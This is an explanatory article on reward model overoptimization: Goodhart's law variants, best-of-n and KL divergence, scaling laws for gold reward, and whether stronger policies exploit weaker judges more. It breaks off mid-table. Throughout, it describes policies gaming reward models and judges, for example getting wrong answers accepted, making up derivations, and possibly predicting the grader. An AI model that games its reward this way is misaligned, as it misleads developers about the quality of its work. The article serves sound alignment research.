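# Overoptimization when policies are more capable than their reward models

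## What is reward model overoptimization, and when is a policy more capable than its reward model?

Reward model overoptimization occurs when a language model is trained so far against a reward model that its score keeps rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. Developers often cannot measure the quality of an answer directly, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to raise the predicted score. The reward model makes mistakes, and with enough training the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

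The policy is the model being trained. It is hard to ask precisely whether overoptimization gets worse when the policy is more capable than its reward model, because "more capable" and "worse" can each mean several things.

### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, labellers read a prompt and two answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a language model, add an output that produces a single number, and fit that number to the comparisons. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂,

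P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) still used this objective alone in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, training eight reward models on 26 million curated pairs. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and a raw score has no natural zero.

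There are two common ways to optimize a policy against a reward model. In each of many steps of reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the weights.

Both methods move the distribution of outputs away from where it started, and the standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π,

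KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over answers y drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. If training made a policy give only answers that used to make up a tenth of its output, each with ten times its old probability, the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to penalize the policy for drifting too far.

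For best-of-n there is a formula in common use:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.91 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, and that it is close to the true value when the n samples are unlikely to include the same answer twice. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but very short ones may not. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

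Besides using a trained reward model, developers also get scores by prompting an ordinary language model, called a judge or verifier, to grade or accept answers. For mathematics and code, they can use programs that check the final answer or run tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as imperfect stand-ins for what the developers want, open to the same kind of failure.

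### Proxy reward, gold reward and the typical curve

The proxy reward is the score that training optimizes. To find out whether the answers are improving, an experimenter needs a better measure that is not used in training, called the gold reward. Studies use different gold rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human labellers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used mathematics problems with known answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used the verdict of a stronger judge from a different model family.

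The proxy–gold gap is the amount by which the proxy score overstates the gold score after optimization. Its absolute size means little by itself, so Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scores to average zero on the starting policy before comparing them. *Rubric Dropout* adds that a fallible gold judge with a constant bias shifts its whole curve by the same amount, so only a gap that widens during training is evidence of a problem.

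As optimization increases, the proxy and gold rewards typically rise together at first, because the reward model is mostly right about ordinary answers. Then the gold reward flattens and begins to fall while the proxy reward keeps climbing. By this stage the policy produces answers unlike those in the labelled comparisons, and the reward model's scores for them are less reliable. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the examples of long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones and repeated rare word fragments that happen to score well. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy may earn high proxy reward on new prompts as well, but that reward is a flawed measure of how good its answers are.

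Correctness does not always improve before it declines. In a small preprint, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, with language-model judges supplying the reward. In the runs that paired the smaller policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25% without rising at any point. Overoptimization strictly means going past a peak, so these runs are better described by the broader term reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward through the proxy's errors instead of through better outputs.

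### Four meanings of "weaker"

A reward model or judge can be weaker than a policy in at least four ways. It can have fewer parameters, be worse at doing the task, be worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or have been trained on labels that missed errors.

Parameter count is the easiest of these to vary, and scaling experiments usually report it. It is a fair guide to capability among models with the same architecture and training data. Liu and colleagues' reward models built on the Qwen3 family averaged 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 points over seven benchmarks as their size increased from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Parameter count is a poor guide when models are trained differently. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, though it scored lower on two of the seven benchmarks. Even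 their smallest model scored about 68% on JudgeBench, a collection of difficult answer pairs, compared with 60% for GPT-4o, then a leading general model.

A judge's skill at the task is how well it solves the problems itself. This definition makes more sense for a prompted language model than for a reward model that can only output a number. Skill at the task may also differ from skill at judging, since checking an answer may take less ability than producing one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) supports this for difficult, open-ended mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, with human annotators deciding which steps were sound, and each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But the comparison somewhat favors checking, because a checker that approved every step would score the same as the solver, and one that rejected every step would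 score higher whenever most steps were wrong.

Accuracy at telling right from wrong is closest to what matters for training. A judge can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). False positives are more dangerous here because they reward the policy for wrong answers. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and it depends on how high a score the judge requires. To compare judges without fixing that threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

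In Wang's experiment, a 7-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.885 on answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter policy before any reinforcement learning, and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.740. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it passed 80% of correct answers. The larger judge then also passed 16% of the wrong answers, and the smaller one passed 45%.

These figures depend on which model wrote the answers being judged. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's solutions. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but 17% of those written by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while strong ones made a mistake early and then reasoned from it consistently, so their wrong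 solutions still looked coherent. A judge can therefore become less accurate merely because the policy it grades has improved.

The remaining weakness is in the labels. Even a large reward model that reproduces its training labels almost perfectly can still reward errors that the labellers did not notice. Gao and colleagues identify this mismatch between labels and human intent as a separate source of overoptimization, which their experiment could not capture. They cite an earlier case in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The help that labellers receive also matters. When Liu and colleagues added data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, their reward model's score rose by an average of 0.4 points. Data from annotators who had search engines, AI assistants and detailed guidelines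 raised it by an average of 3.2 points.

Three of Wang's judges show how much these measures can differ. All three graded the same policy, which has 1.5 billion parameters and solves 61% of the test problems.

| Judge | Parameters | Test problems solved | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 58.5% | 0.702 | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.5 billion | 60.5% | 0.677 | 55.5% |
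| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3 billion | not recorded | 0.697 | 53.9% |

Saying that a policy is "more capable than its judge" means little without specifying a measure. The policy here is larger than the first judge, the same size as the second and smaller than the third. It solves problems about as well as the two judges for which there is a figure, and those judges differ by only two percentage points, or four problems out of 200. The smallest judge has a slightly higher AUC than the others, but Wang computed no margin of error for its lead over the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, so the ordering is not established. A fivefold difference in parameters gave no visible advantage in judging.

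Whether the policy is more capable than its reward model can also change during a run. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the policy started out slightly worse at the task than its judge and overtook it after a little training.

### What to hold equal when comparing exploitation

Comparing how much two policies exploit their reward models requires holding the amount of optimization equal. That amount is usually measured by training steps, KL divergence or proxy score, and the choice of measure can change the result.

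Training steps are easy to count and correspond roughly to the amount of compute used, but they are a poor measure of how far a policy has moved, because that depends on the learning rate and other settings. For example, Kenton and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version in which a critic argues against each answer. The second version ran at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to train the policy to solve problems, so those settings alone would make the policy change more slowly per step.

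KL divergence corrects for this within a single optimization method, and Gao and colleagues obtained clean curves by plotting gold reward against it. The correction fails when comparing different methods. They found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same deterioration. Best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of this divergence may affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL divergence.

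Because the proxy score is what is being optimized, it is natural to compare policies by how much gold reward they have gained at a given proxy score. Gao and colleagues found reinforcement learning and best-of-n much more alike when compared this way. The comparison is harder when the reward models differ, because their scales may not match. Stronger policies also start with better answers and have less to gain, so two policies with the same score may have changed by different amounts.

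Exploitation can also be measured by its onset, how soon a policy begins to exploit a judge, or by its depth, the share of wrong answers the judge ends up accepting. The result can depend on how onset is defined. Wang measured the rise in the judge's false-positive rate as a fraction of the largest possible rise. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the study estimated that the 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached one half in slightly under half as many steps as the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Taken alone, this would suggest that the larger policy exploits the judge sooner. But at a threshold of 0.3, there was no detectable difference between the two policies in either steps or KL. The smaller policy's runs settled just below one half, and three of the four never reached it.

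### Why the question matters now

Developers are likely to use weak judges to grade strong policies. A judge has to read every answer the policy produces in training, and in Kenton and colleagues' runs it gave eight separate verdicts on each, so developers have good reason to choose a judge that takes little compute to run. Kenton and colleagues also expect developers to use a model of the previous generation to train the next. Their experiment imitates that situation with a larger model as the policy and a smaller one from the same generation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge solved about 66% of the competition-style mathematics problems itself. When its verdicts were the only source of reward on answers, the reward went up, accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined, and the verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key.

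Human supervisors face the same difficulty when policies take on work that is slow or hard to check. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of long documents, records of what a coding agent did, and open-ended research. Tasks like these have no answer key, so the developer sees only the rising reward and can't use accuracy to choose a version of the policy from before the decline.

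## Why might a stronger policy exploit a reward model more, and why might it not?

A stronger policy can write more of the answers that fool a reward model, and also more of the answers the developer wanted. The kind of mistakes the reward model makes largely determines whether a stronger policy exploits it more than a weaker one does.

### How a proxy fails under optimization

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four effects that are usually all called Goodhart's law, three of which matter most here.

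Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. If a score is true quality plus noise, the highest-scoring answers tend to have both good quality and noise that raised their scores, so they are worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is usually mild because a higher score is still some evidence of a better answer.

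Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches answers for which the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give an example in which longer answers were always better in the labelled comparisons. A reward model may then learn that longer is better without limit, and training pushes the policy past the length at which extra words help. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to explain most of the fall in gold reward in their experiments.

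Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that has its own goals and works against the measure. With a reward model, this would mean that the policy actively manipulates the score it receives. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws may break down for models that can.

The remaining effect, causal Goodhart, occurs when training increases a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. They expected it to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

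### A worked example with random error

Even the mildest effect can hit a stronger policy harder. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose that a policy's answers to a prompt vary in true quality, X, and that the reward model adds an error, Z. Both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other, and the proxy score is X + Z. Now select an answer whose proxy score is z standard deviations above the average. The proxy has risen by z·√(VarX + VarZ). Gao and colleagues proved that in this case quality accounts for a fraction VarX/(VarX + VarZ) of the rise, on average, and error accounts for the rest. Therefore

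gain in quality = z·VarX / √(VarX + VarZ)

proxy–gold gap = z·VarZ / √(VarX + VarZ).

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 sampling gives these results:

| Policy | VarX | VarZ | Gain in quality | Proxy–gold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Stronger, quality varies less | 0.25 | 1 | 0.56 | 2.24 |
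| Stronger, quality and error both vary less | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Stronger, quality varies more | 4 | 1 | 4.49 | 1.12 |

In the second row, the stronger policy's answers are similar in quality, so selection mostly favors answers that the reward model overrates. This is also true when the policies are compared at the same rise in proxy score instead of the same n, where error accounts for 80% of the rise with the stronger policy and 50% with the weaker one. The stronger policy may still give better answers after selection, because it gains less but starts from a higher quality.

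The second row assumes that the stronger policy's quality varies less and that the reward model's errors vary as much as before. If the errors shrink in the same proportion, as in the third row, the gap is half the weaker policy's. If the stronger policy sometimes solves a hard problem and sometimes fails, its quality may vary more, as in the fourth row, and selection then works well. An experimenter could find out which row is realistic by drawing many answers to each prompt and scoring them with both the proxy and the gold reward.

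The assumptions of independence and normality also matter, because under these assumptions expected quality never falls, however large n becomes. The falls that experimenters observe must therefore come from another kind of Goodhart effect or from errors with a different distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed, for example, that long-tailed errors can make further optimization harmful.

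### Reasons to expect more exploitation

**A larger set of reachable policies.** If a stronger policy can learn to do everything a weaker one can, and more besides, it can also learn every exploit the weaker one can. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a single-author framework paper without new language-model experiments, states this formally. Let g(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π minus its average true reward. If every policy in a set A also belongs to a set B, then

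largest g(π) in A ≤ largest g(π) in B.

The proof takes one line, since the maximum over B already considers every policy in A.

The result applies only if one set contains the other, which is hard to establish for two language models. Both can in principle write anything, because a standard language model gives every permitted sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, but they differ in what they can write often enough to matter after a practical amount of training. A limit on KL divergence complicates the comparison further, because two policies that start from different distributions and are each allowed to move 10 nats can reach sets that overlap without either containing the other.

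Wahi also warns that a search over a larger set may miss an exploit that a more structured search finds quickly. The inequality concerns the worst policy in each set, so it does not predict which policy training will find, or how soon.

An example with five possible outputs shows why it matters which outputs the proxy overrates. Wahi compares a method that can shift probability freely among the outputs with a restricted method that can adjust only one parameter, within limits. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, the free method first raises true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 at its strongest setting. The restricted method ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate probability on the worst output. When the proxy instead overrates a poor output that is already common, the restricted method lowers true reward to 0.04.

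*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of available policies in opposite orders. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on which policies are available. In one example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which would do twice as much good. If the robot could clean only one room, no such reversal would occur, because each room is worth the same. The same proxy becomes hackable when the robot is capable enough to clean two.

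They proved that, over all policies that may choose actions at random, a proxy and a true reward can avoid such reversals only if one of them is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the result for any set that contains a policy and every sufficiently small variation on it (an open subset). This is strong evidence that perfect proxies are rare, but it does not distinguish strong policies from weak ones, because even a weak policy that can vary in this way has reversals available to it.

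A stronger policy may use longer arguments or methods that were absent from the model-written answers the reward model learned from, and extremal Goodhart would appear on these unfamiliar answers. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Under this definition, the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. A reward model that correlates well with the true reward on a weak model's answers may therefore correlate poorly on a strong model's answers.

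However, unfamiliar answers do not always lead to exploitation. The reward model may score a good but unusual answer too low, which wastes the policy's ability but doesn't reward a mistake. Distance from the starting policy is also an unreliable guide to exploitation. Wahi gives a case in which a policy that moves 0.013 nats toward an output that the proxy overrates has a larger gap than a policy that moves 0.28 nats away from it.

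**Wrong answers that look right.** Zhou and colleagues found that the verifier rejected 68% of the weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of the strong model's. Suppose the models were trained with a reward of 1 for accepted solutions and 0 for rejected ones, and the verifier accepted every correct solution. A correct solution would then earn on average 0.68 more than a wrong one from the weak model but only 0.17 more than a wrong one from the strong model, a quarter as much.

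A separate language model found fewer surface errors in the stronger models' solutions, which supports Zhou and colleagues' explanation of why verifiers reject them less often. None of the models they tested had trained against the verifiers, so training had not selected their mistakes for getting past the verifiers. Such training could favour whichever mistakes the verifier misses. It could also favour invented reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that if the evaluator ignores the intermediate steps, a policy that guesses an answer and makes up a derivation gets the same score as one that reasons carefully.

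**Predicting the grader.** A sufficiently capable policy might work out how its grader assigns scores and write answers to suit, although exploitation does not require this. As Wahi notes, an optimizer that keeps whatever scores well will concentrate on the grader's mistakes even if it has no representation of them. But reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the policy produces. If an exploit appears once in a million answers, a policy that finds exploits only by chance may never produce it in training, whereas one that can reason about the grader might produce it in the first few attempts. This ability would therefore mostly affect when exploitation starts, and it would also let the policy find exploits that are too rare to discover by chance.

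### Reasons to expect no more exploitation, or less

**A policy that can solve the problem has less need to exploit the reward model.** Suppose a weaker policy solves 40% of problems and a stronger one solves 90%. Suppose also that the judge accepts 32% of the weaker policy's wrong answers and 83% of the stronger policy's, as Zhou and colleagues' rejection rates imply. The judge would then accept wrong answers in 19% of the weaker policy's attempts (60% × 32%) and 8% of the stronger policy's (10% × 83%). It would miss a larger share of the stronger policy's mistakes but reward fewer of them overall, because the stronger policy makes so few.

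*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar explanation for coding agents, which it graded with test suites instead of a reward model. Stronger agents had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests, and the paper suggests that these agents are better at inferring what the tests were meant to require. A weak agent can also fail the hidden tests because it cannot build the program, so a smaller gap may reflect greater skill without any change in the tendency to exploit.

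This advantage disappears on problems that are too hard for either policy. It can also disappear on easy problems, because once nearly every answer is correct, the remaining differences in score may be mostly error, as in the second row of the Gaussian example.

**The reward model's errors stay the same.** A reward model with fixed weights gives a given answer to a given prompt the same score whichever policy wrote it. If two policies can both produce its highest-scoring answers, enough training should lead both to the same exploits, and the stronger one would at most find them sooner. This argument fails if some exploits require skills the weaker policy lacks, such as writing a long, coherent but false proof. A judge can also be good enough without matching the policy at the task. *Hard2Verify* finds that models check steps more reliably than they write them, and takes this as a reason to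 hope that verifiers need not be as powerful as the models they check.

**A larger policy may only be a better prior.** Gao and colleagues suggested this after finding that two policies of different sizes overoptimized by about the same amount. Their suggestion draws on *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which shows that the ideal result of training with a KL penalty has the form of a Bayesian update:

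π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. The starting policy π₀ acts as the prior, and the reward r acts as the evidence. An answer becomes more likely in proportion to the exponential of its reward, and this factor is the same for every policy, up to the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Greater size can then affect the result only by changing π₀. Since Gao and colleagues first trained their policies to imitate human demonstrations, a larger policy might just imitate those demonstrations more accurately, without putting any more pressure on the reward model.

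The formula describes the ideal end point, but actual training may stop well short of it, and different policies may learn at different speeds. The prior, π₀, can also matter a great deal. If a stronger policy's wrong answers are more convincing, π₀ already produces more answers that the reward model overrates, and the update will favour them. The hypothesis is most plausible when both policies start as imitators of the same people, and less plausible when they have already been through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

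### What an experiment could check

Each argument leads to a different expectation when a weaker and a stronger policy train against the same reward model.

| Argument | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Larger reachable set | With very thorough search, the stronger policy's largest gap is at least as large. Its onset may be earlier or later. |
| Less varied quality | Under best-of-n, the ratio of error variance to quality variance, measured beforehand, predicts which policy has the larger gap. |
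| Unfamiliar answers | The reward model ranks the stronger policy's answers less accurately, and new labels on those answers remove the extra gap. |
| Convincing mistakes | The judge accepts more of the stronger policy's wrong answers before any training. |
| Predicting the grader | Giving the stronger policy information about the grader makes hacking start sooner, and does so less for the weaker policy. |
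| Cheaper honest success | The stronger policy exploits less on problems that only it can solve, and has no advantage on problems that neither can solve. |
| Same errors | The policies differ in onset but reach the same depth after enough training. |
| Better prior | Policies trained on the same demonstrations reach their peak gold reward at the same KL divergence, with the same gap. |

Several of these reasons can hold at once. For example, a stronger policy could make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could be more convincing. An experiment therefore needs to report both the share of all answers that are wrong and, separately, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

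The two policies should also differ as little as possible in anything other than capability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, declines to infer any general effect of scale from differences in hacking rates between models. It asks researchers to report whether a model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. It also cites a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a variant tuned with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. With a difference that large inside one model family, researchers comparing a small model with a large one could easily mistake an effect of training for an effect of capability.

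## How much does a larger or better-trained reward model help?

Gao and colleagues found that a policy gains more gold reward, and starts to lose it later, when its reward model is larger or is trained on more comparisons. Increasing either has diminishing returns. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set only roughly predicts how well it will work when a policy is optimized against it.

### A large reward model in place of human labellers

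Collecting enough human comparisons to fit a scaling law is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT project as the gold reward. It scored pairs of answers written by the policy and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The team trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and used the other 10,000 to measure validation loss, which is high when a reward model gives a low probability to the labelled preference.

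The proxy reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy always had 1.2 billion. The experimenters optimized the policy against each proxy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The smallest proxy was 1/400 the size of the policy and the largest was 2.5 times its size, so by parameter count the policy was more capable than some proxies and less capable than others.

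The gold model was larger than every proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that experimenters usually do this because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully, and a much larger gold model is similarly hard for the proxy to capture.

In one example from the experiment of what a small proxy can reward, a proxy with 12 million parameters picks the best of n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

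| Samples | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado full of debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores on a single prompt are noisier than the averages behind the scaling laws. The last row also shows that the gold model makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole higher than the sponge.

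### Two laws for the gold reward

Both laws measure distance from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. If the starting policy's average gold reward is set to zero, the average gold reward R after optimization is approximately

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold reward rises, and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts the rise.

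Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β. (The caption to the paper's graph of predicted peaks gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that distance α − β log d equals β, so the peak gold reward is βd.

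The coefficients in this example are invented, with α = 1 throughout:

| Method | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.1 | 5 | 25 nats | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 nats | 5.02 |

For best-of-n, halving β doubles the peak gold reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. With β = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt to reach. With a better proxy that has β = 0.1, the peak is at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples, so in practice a developer using best-of-n would never reach it. A developer who stopped at 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats, would be past the peak with β = 0.2, at a gold reward of 1.16. With β = 0.1, the gold reward would be 2.16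 and still rising.

For reinforcement learning, halving β moves the peak much further because β appears in an exponent. This also makes the predicted peak sensitive to small errors in β. If β were 0.22 instead of 0.25, the last row's peak would be at d = 34.7 instead of 20.1. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

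Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data from up to 1,000 samples, and the law then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000 samples, which they had not yet collected. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the laws predict a policy's gold reward but don't directly predict the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

### What changes as the reward model grows

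For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy, and only β changed, falling as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues interpret the fall in β as a steady improvement in how well reward models score unfamiliar answers.

They report no break in these trends near 1.2 billion parameters, where the reward model and the policy are the same size. We would expect a break there if overoptimization depended on whether the policy was larger than its reward model. The results suggest that a larger reward model helps whether or not it is already larger than the policy. Changing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters made much less difference.

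If the trend is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in reward model size reduces β by about the same amount. If that continued far enough, β would reach zero and the gold reward would never peak. The trend must level off before then if larger reward models still have errors that a policy can exploit. The experiment could not show at what size this happens, because its largest proxy had 3 billion parameters and learned from a gold model only twice that size.

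### What changes with more comparisons

Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, although α and β changed less regularly than they did with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Larger proxies improved faster beyond that threshold, but they did not reach it with many fewer comparisons. Gao and colleagues caution that this result contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be specific to their setup.

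Training repeatedly on the same comparisons helped much less than training on new ones. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a validation loss of log 2, or about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686. Four passes reduced it to 0.684 but did not change the gold reward after optimization. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially higher gold reward.

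Gao and colleagues also tested whether two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust when one is larger and the other was trained on more data. If so, a developer could choose whichever improvement was cheaper and check it without optimizing a policy. They compared validation loss with gold reward at best-of-1,000 and described the evidence for the hypothesis as weak. Their proxy reward models also shared an architecture, a gold model and a source of answers, so the result is much weaker evidence about unrelated reward models that do equally well on a public benchmark.

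### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a preprint from September, asked how much gold reward a given number of comparisons can support. Their theory starts with a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution. A prompt makes some of the responses admissible as answers. The policy must choose among them using only comparisons that labellers made beforehand. Its average gain in gold reward over the starting policy is then at most

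σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold reward across responses, K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that any given response is admissible for a prompt. When p is larger, comparisons made for one prompt are more useful for others.

The first term comes from the KL divergence needed to change the policy. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by δ requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/(2σ²), so a divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K).

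The second term comes from the limited information in the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average no more than 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about unlabelled responses, so choosing one gives only average reward. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of N such draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N). The added 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an unlabelled response.

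The bound holds however a developer uses the comparisons, so a larger reward model may get more out of the same labels but can't raise the bound. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons that pairs every response with every other among about √(2M) responses, which gives a full ranking when the labels contain no errors. With many comparisons and a large KL budget, the gain from this set is at least about 1/√2, or 71%, of the upper bound.

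They recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information in the labels and a larger one risks overoptimization. The bound shows only that gains must level off, not how far the gold reward will fall if a developer continues past that point.

### Testing the limit

To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label pairs of answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold reward across all values of n. They fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to these peaks across ten training set sizes.

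For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the predicted √(log M) curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks. A log M curve explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish from the predicted form, while √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. For the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter proxies, the √(log M) curve explained 98.9% and 97.2%, and it predicted the peaks significantly better than all three alternatives.

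In further runs, random noise flipped about a third of the labels for the two smaller proxies. The predicted curve still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation, although log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

These fits are strong, but each had only ten points and its own a and b. They support very slow growth with the number of labels, but they don't test the constants in the bound or show how much more gold reward the largest proxy obtained than the smallest. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, which was only approximately true. In the four prompts that the researchers examined, gold scores had longer tails on the low side.

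The formula shows how little additional labels might buy. The value of p matters here, and nobody measured it. Best-of-8,192 permits about 8 nats of divergence, so the labels could have been the tighter limit at 300,000 comparisons only if p was below about 0.005. The table gives the upper bound for that value and for p = 1, assuming a KL budget large enough not to matter:

| Comparisons | Largest gain, p = 1 | Largest gain, p = 0.005 |
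|---|---|---|
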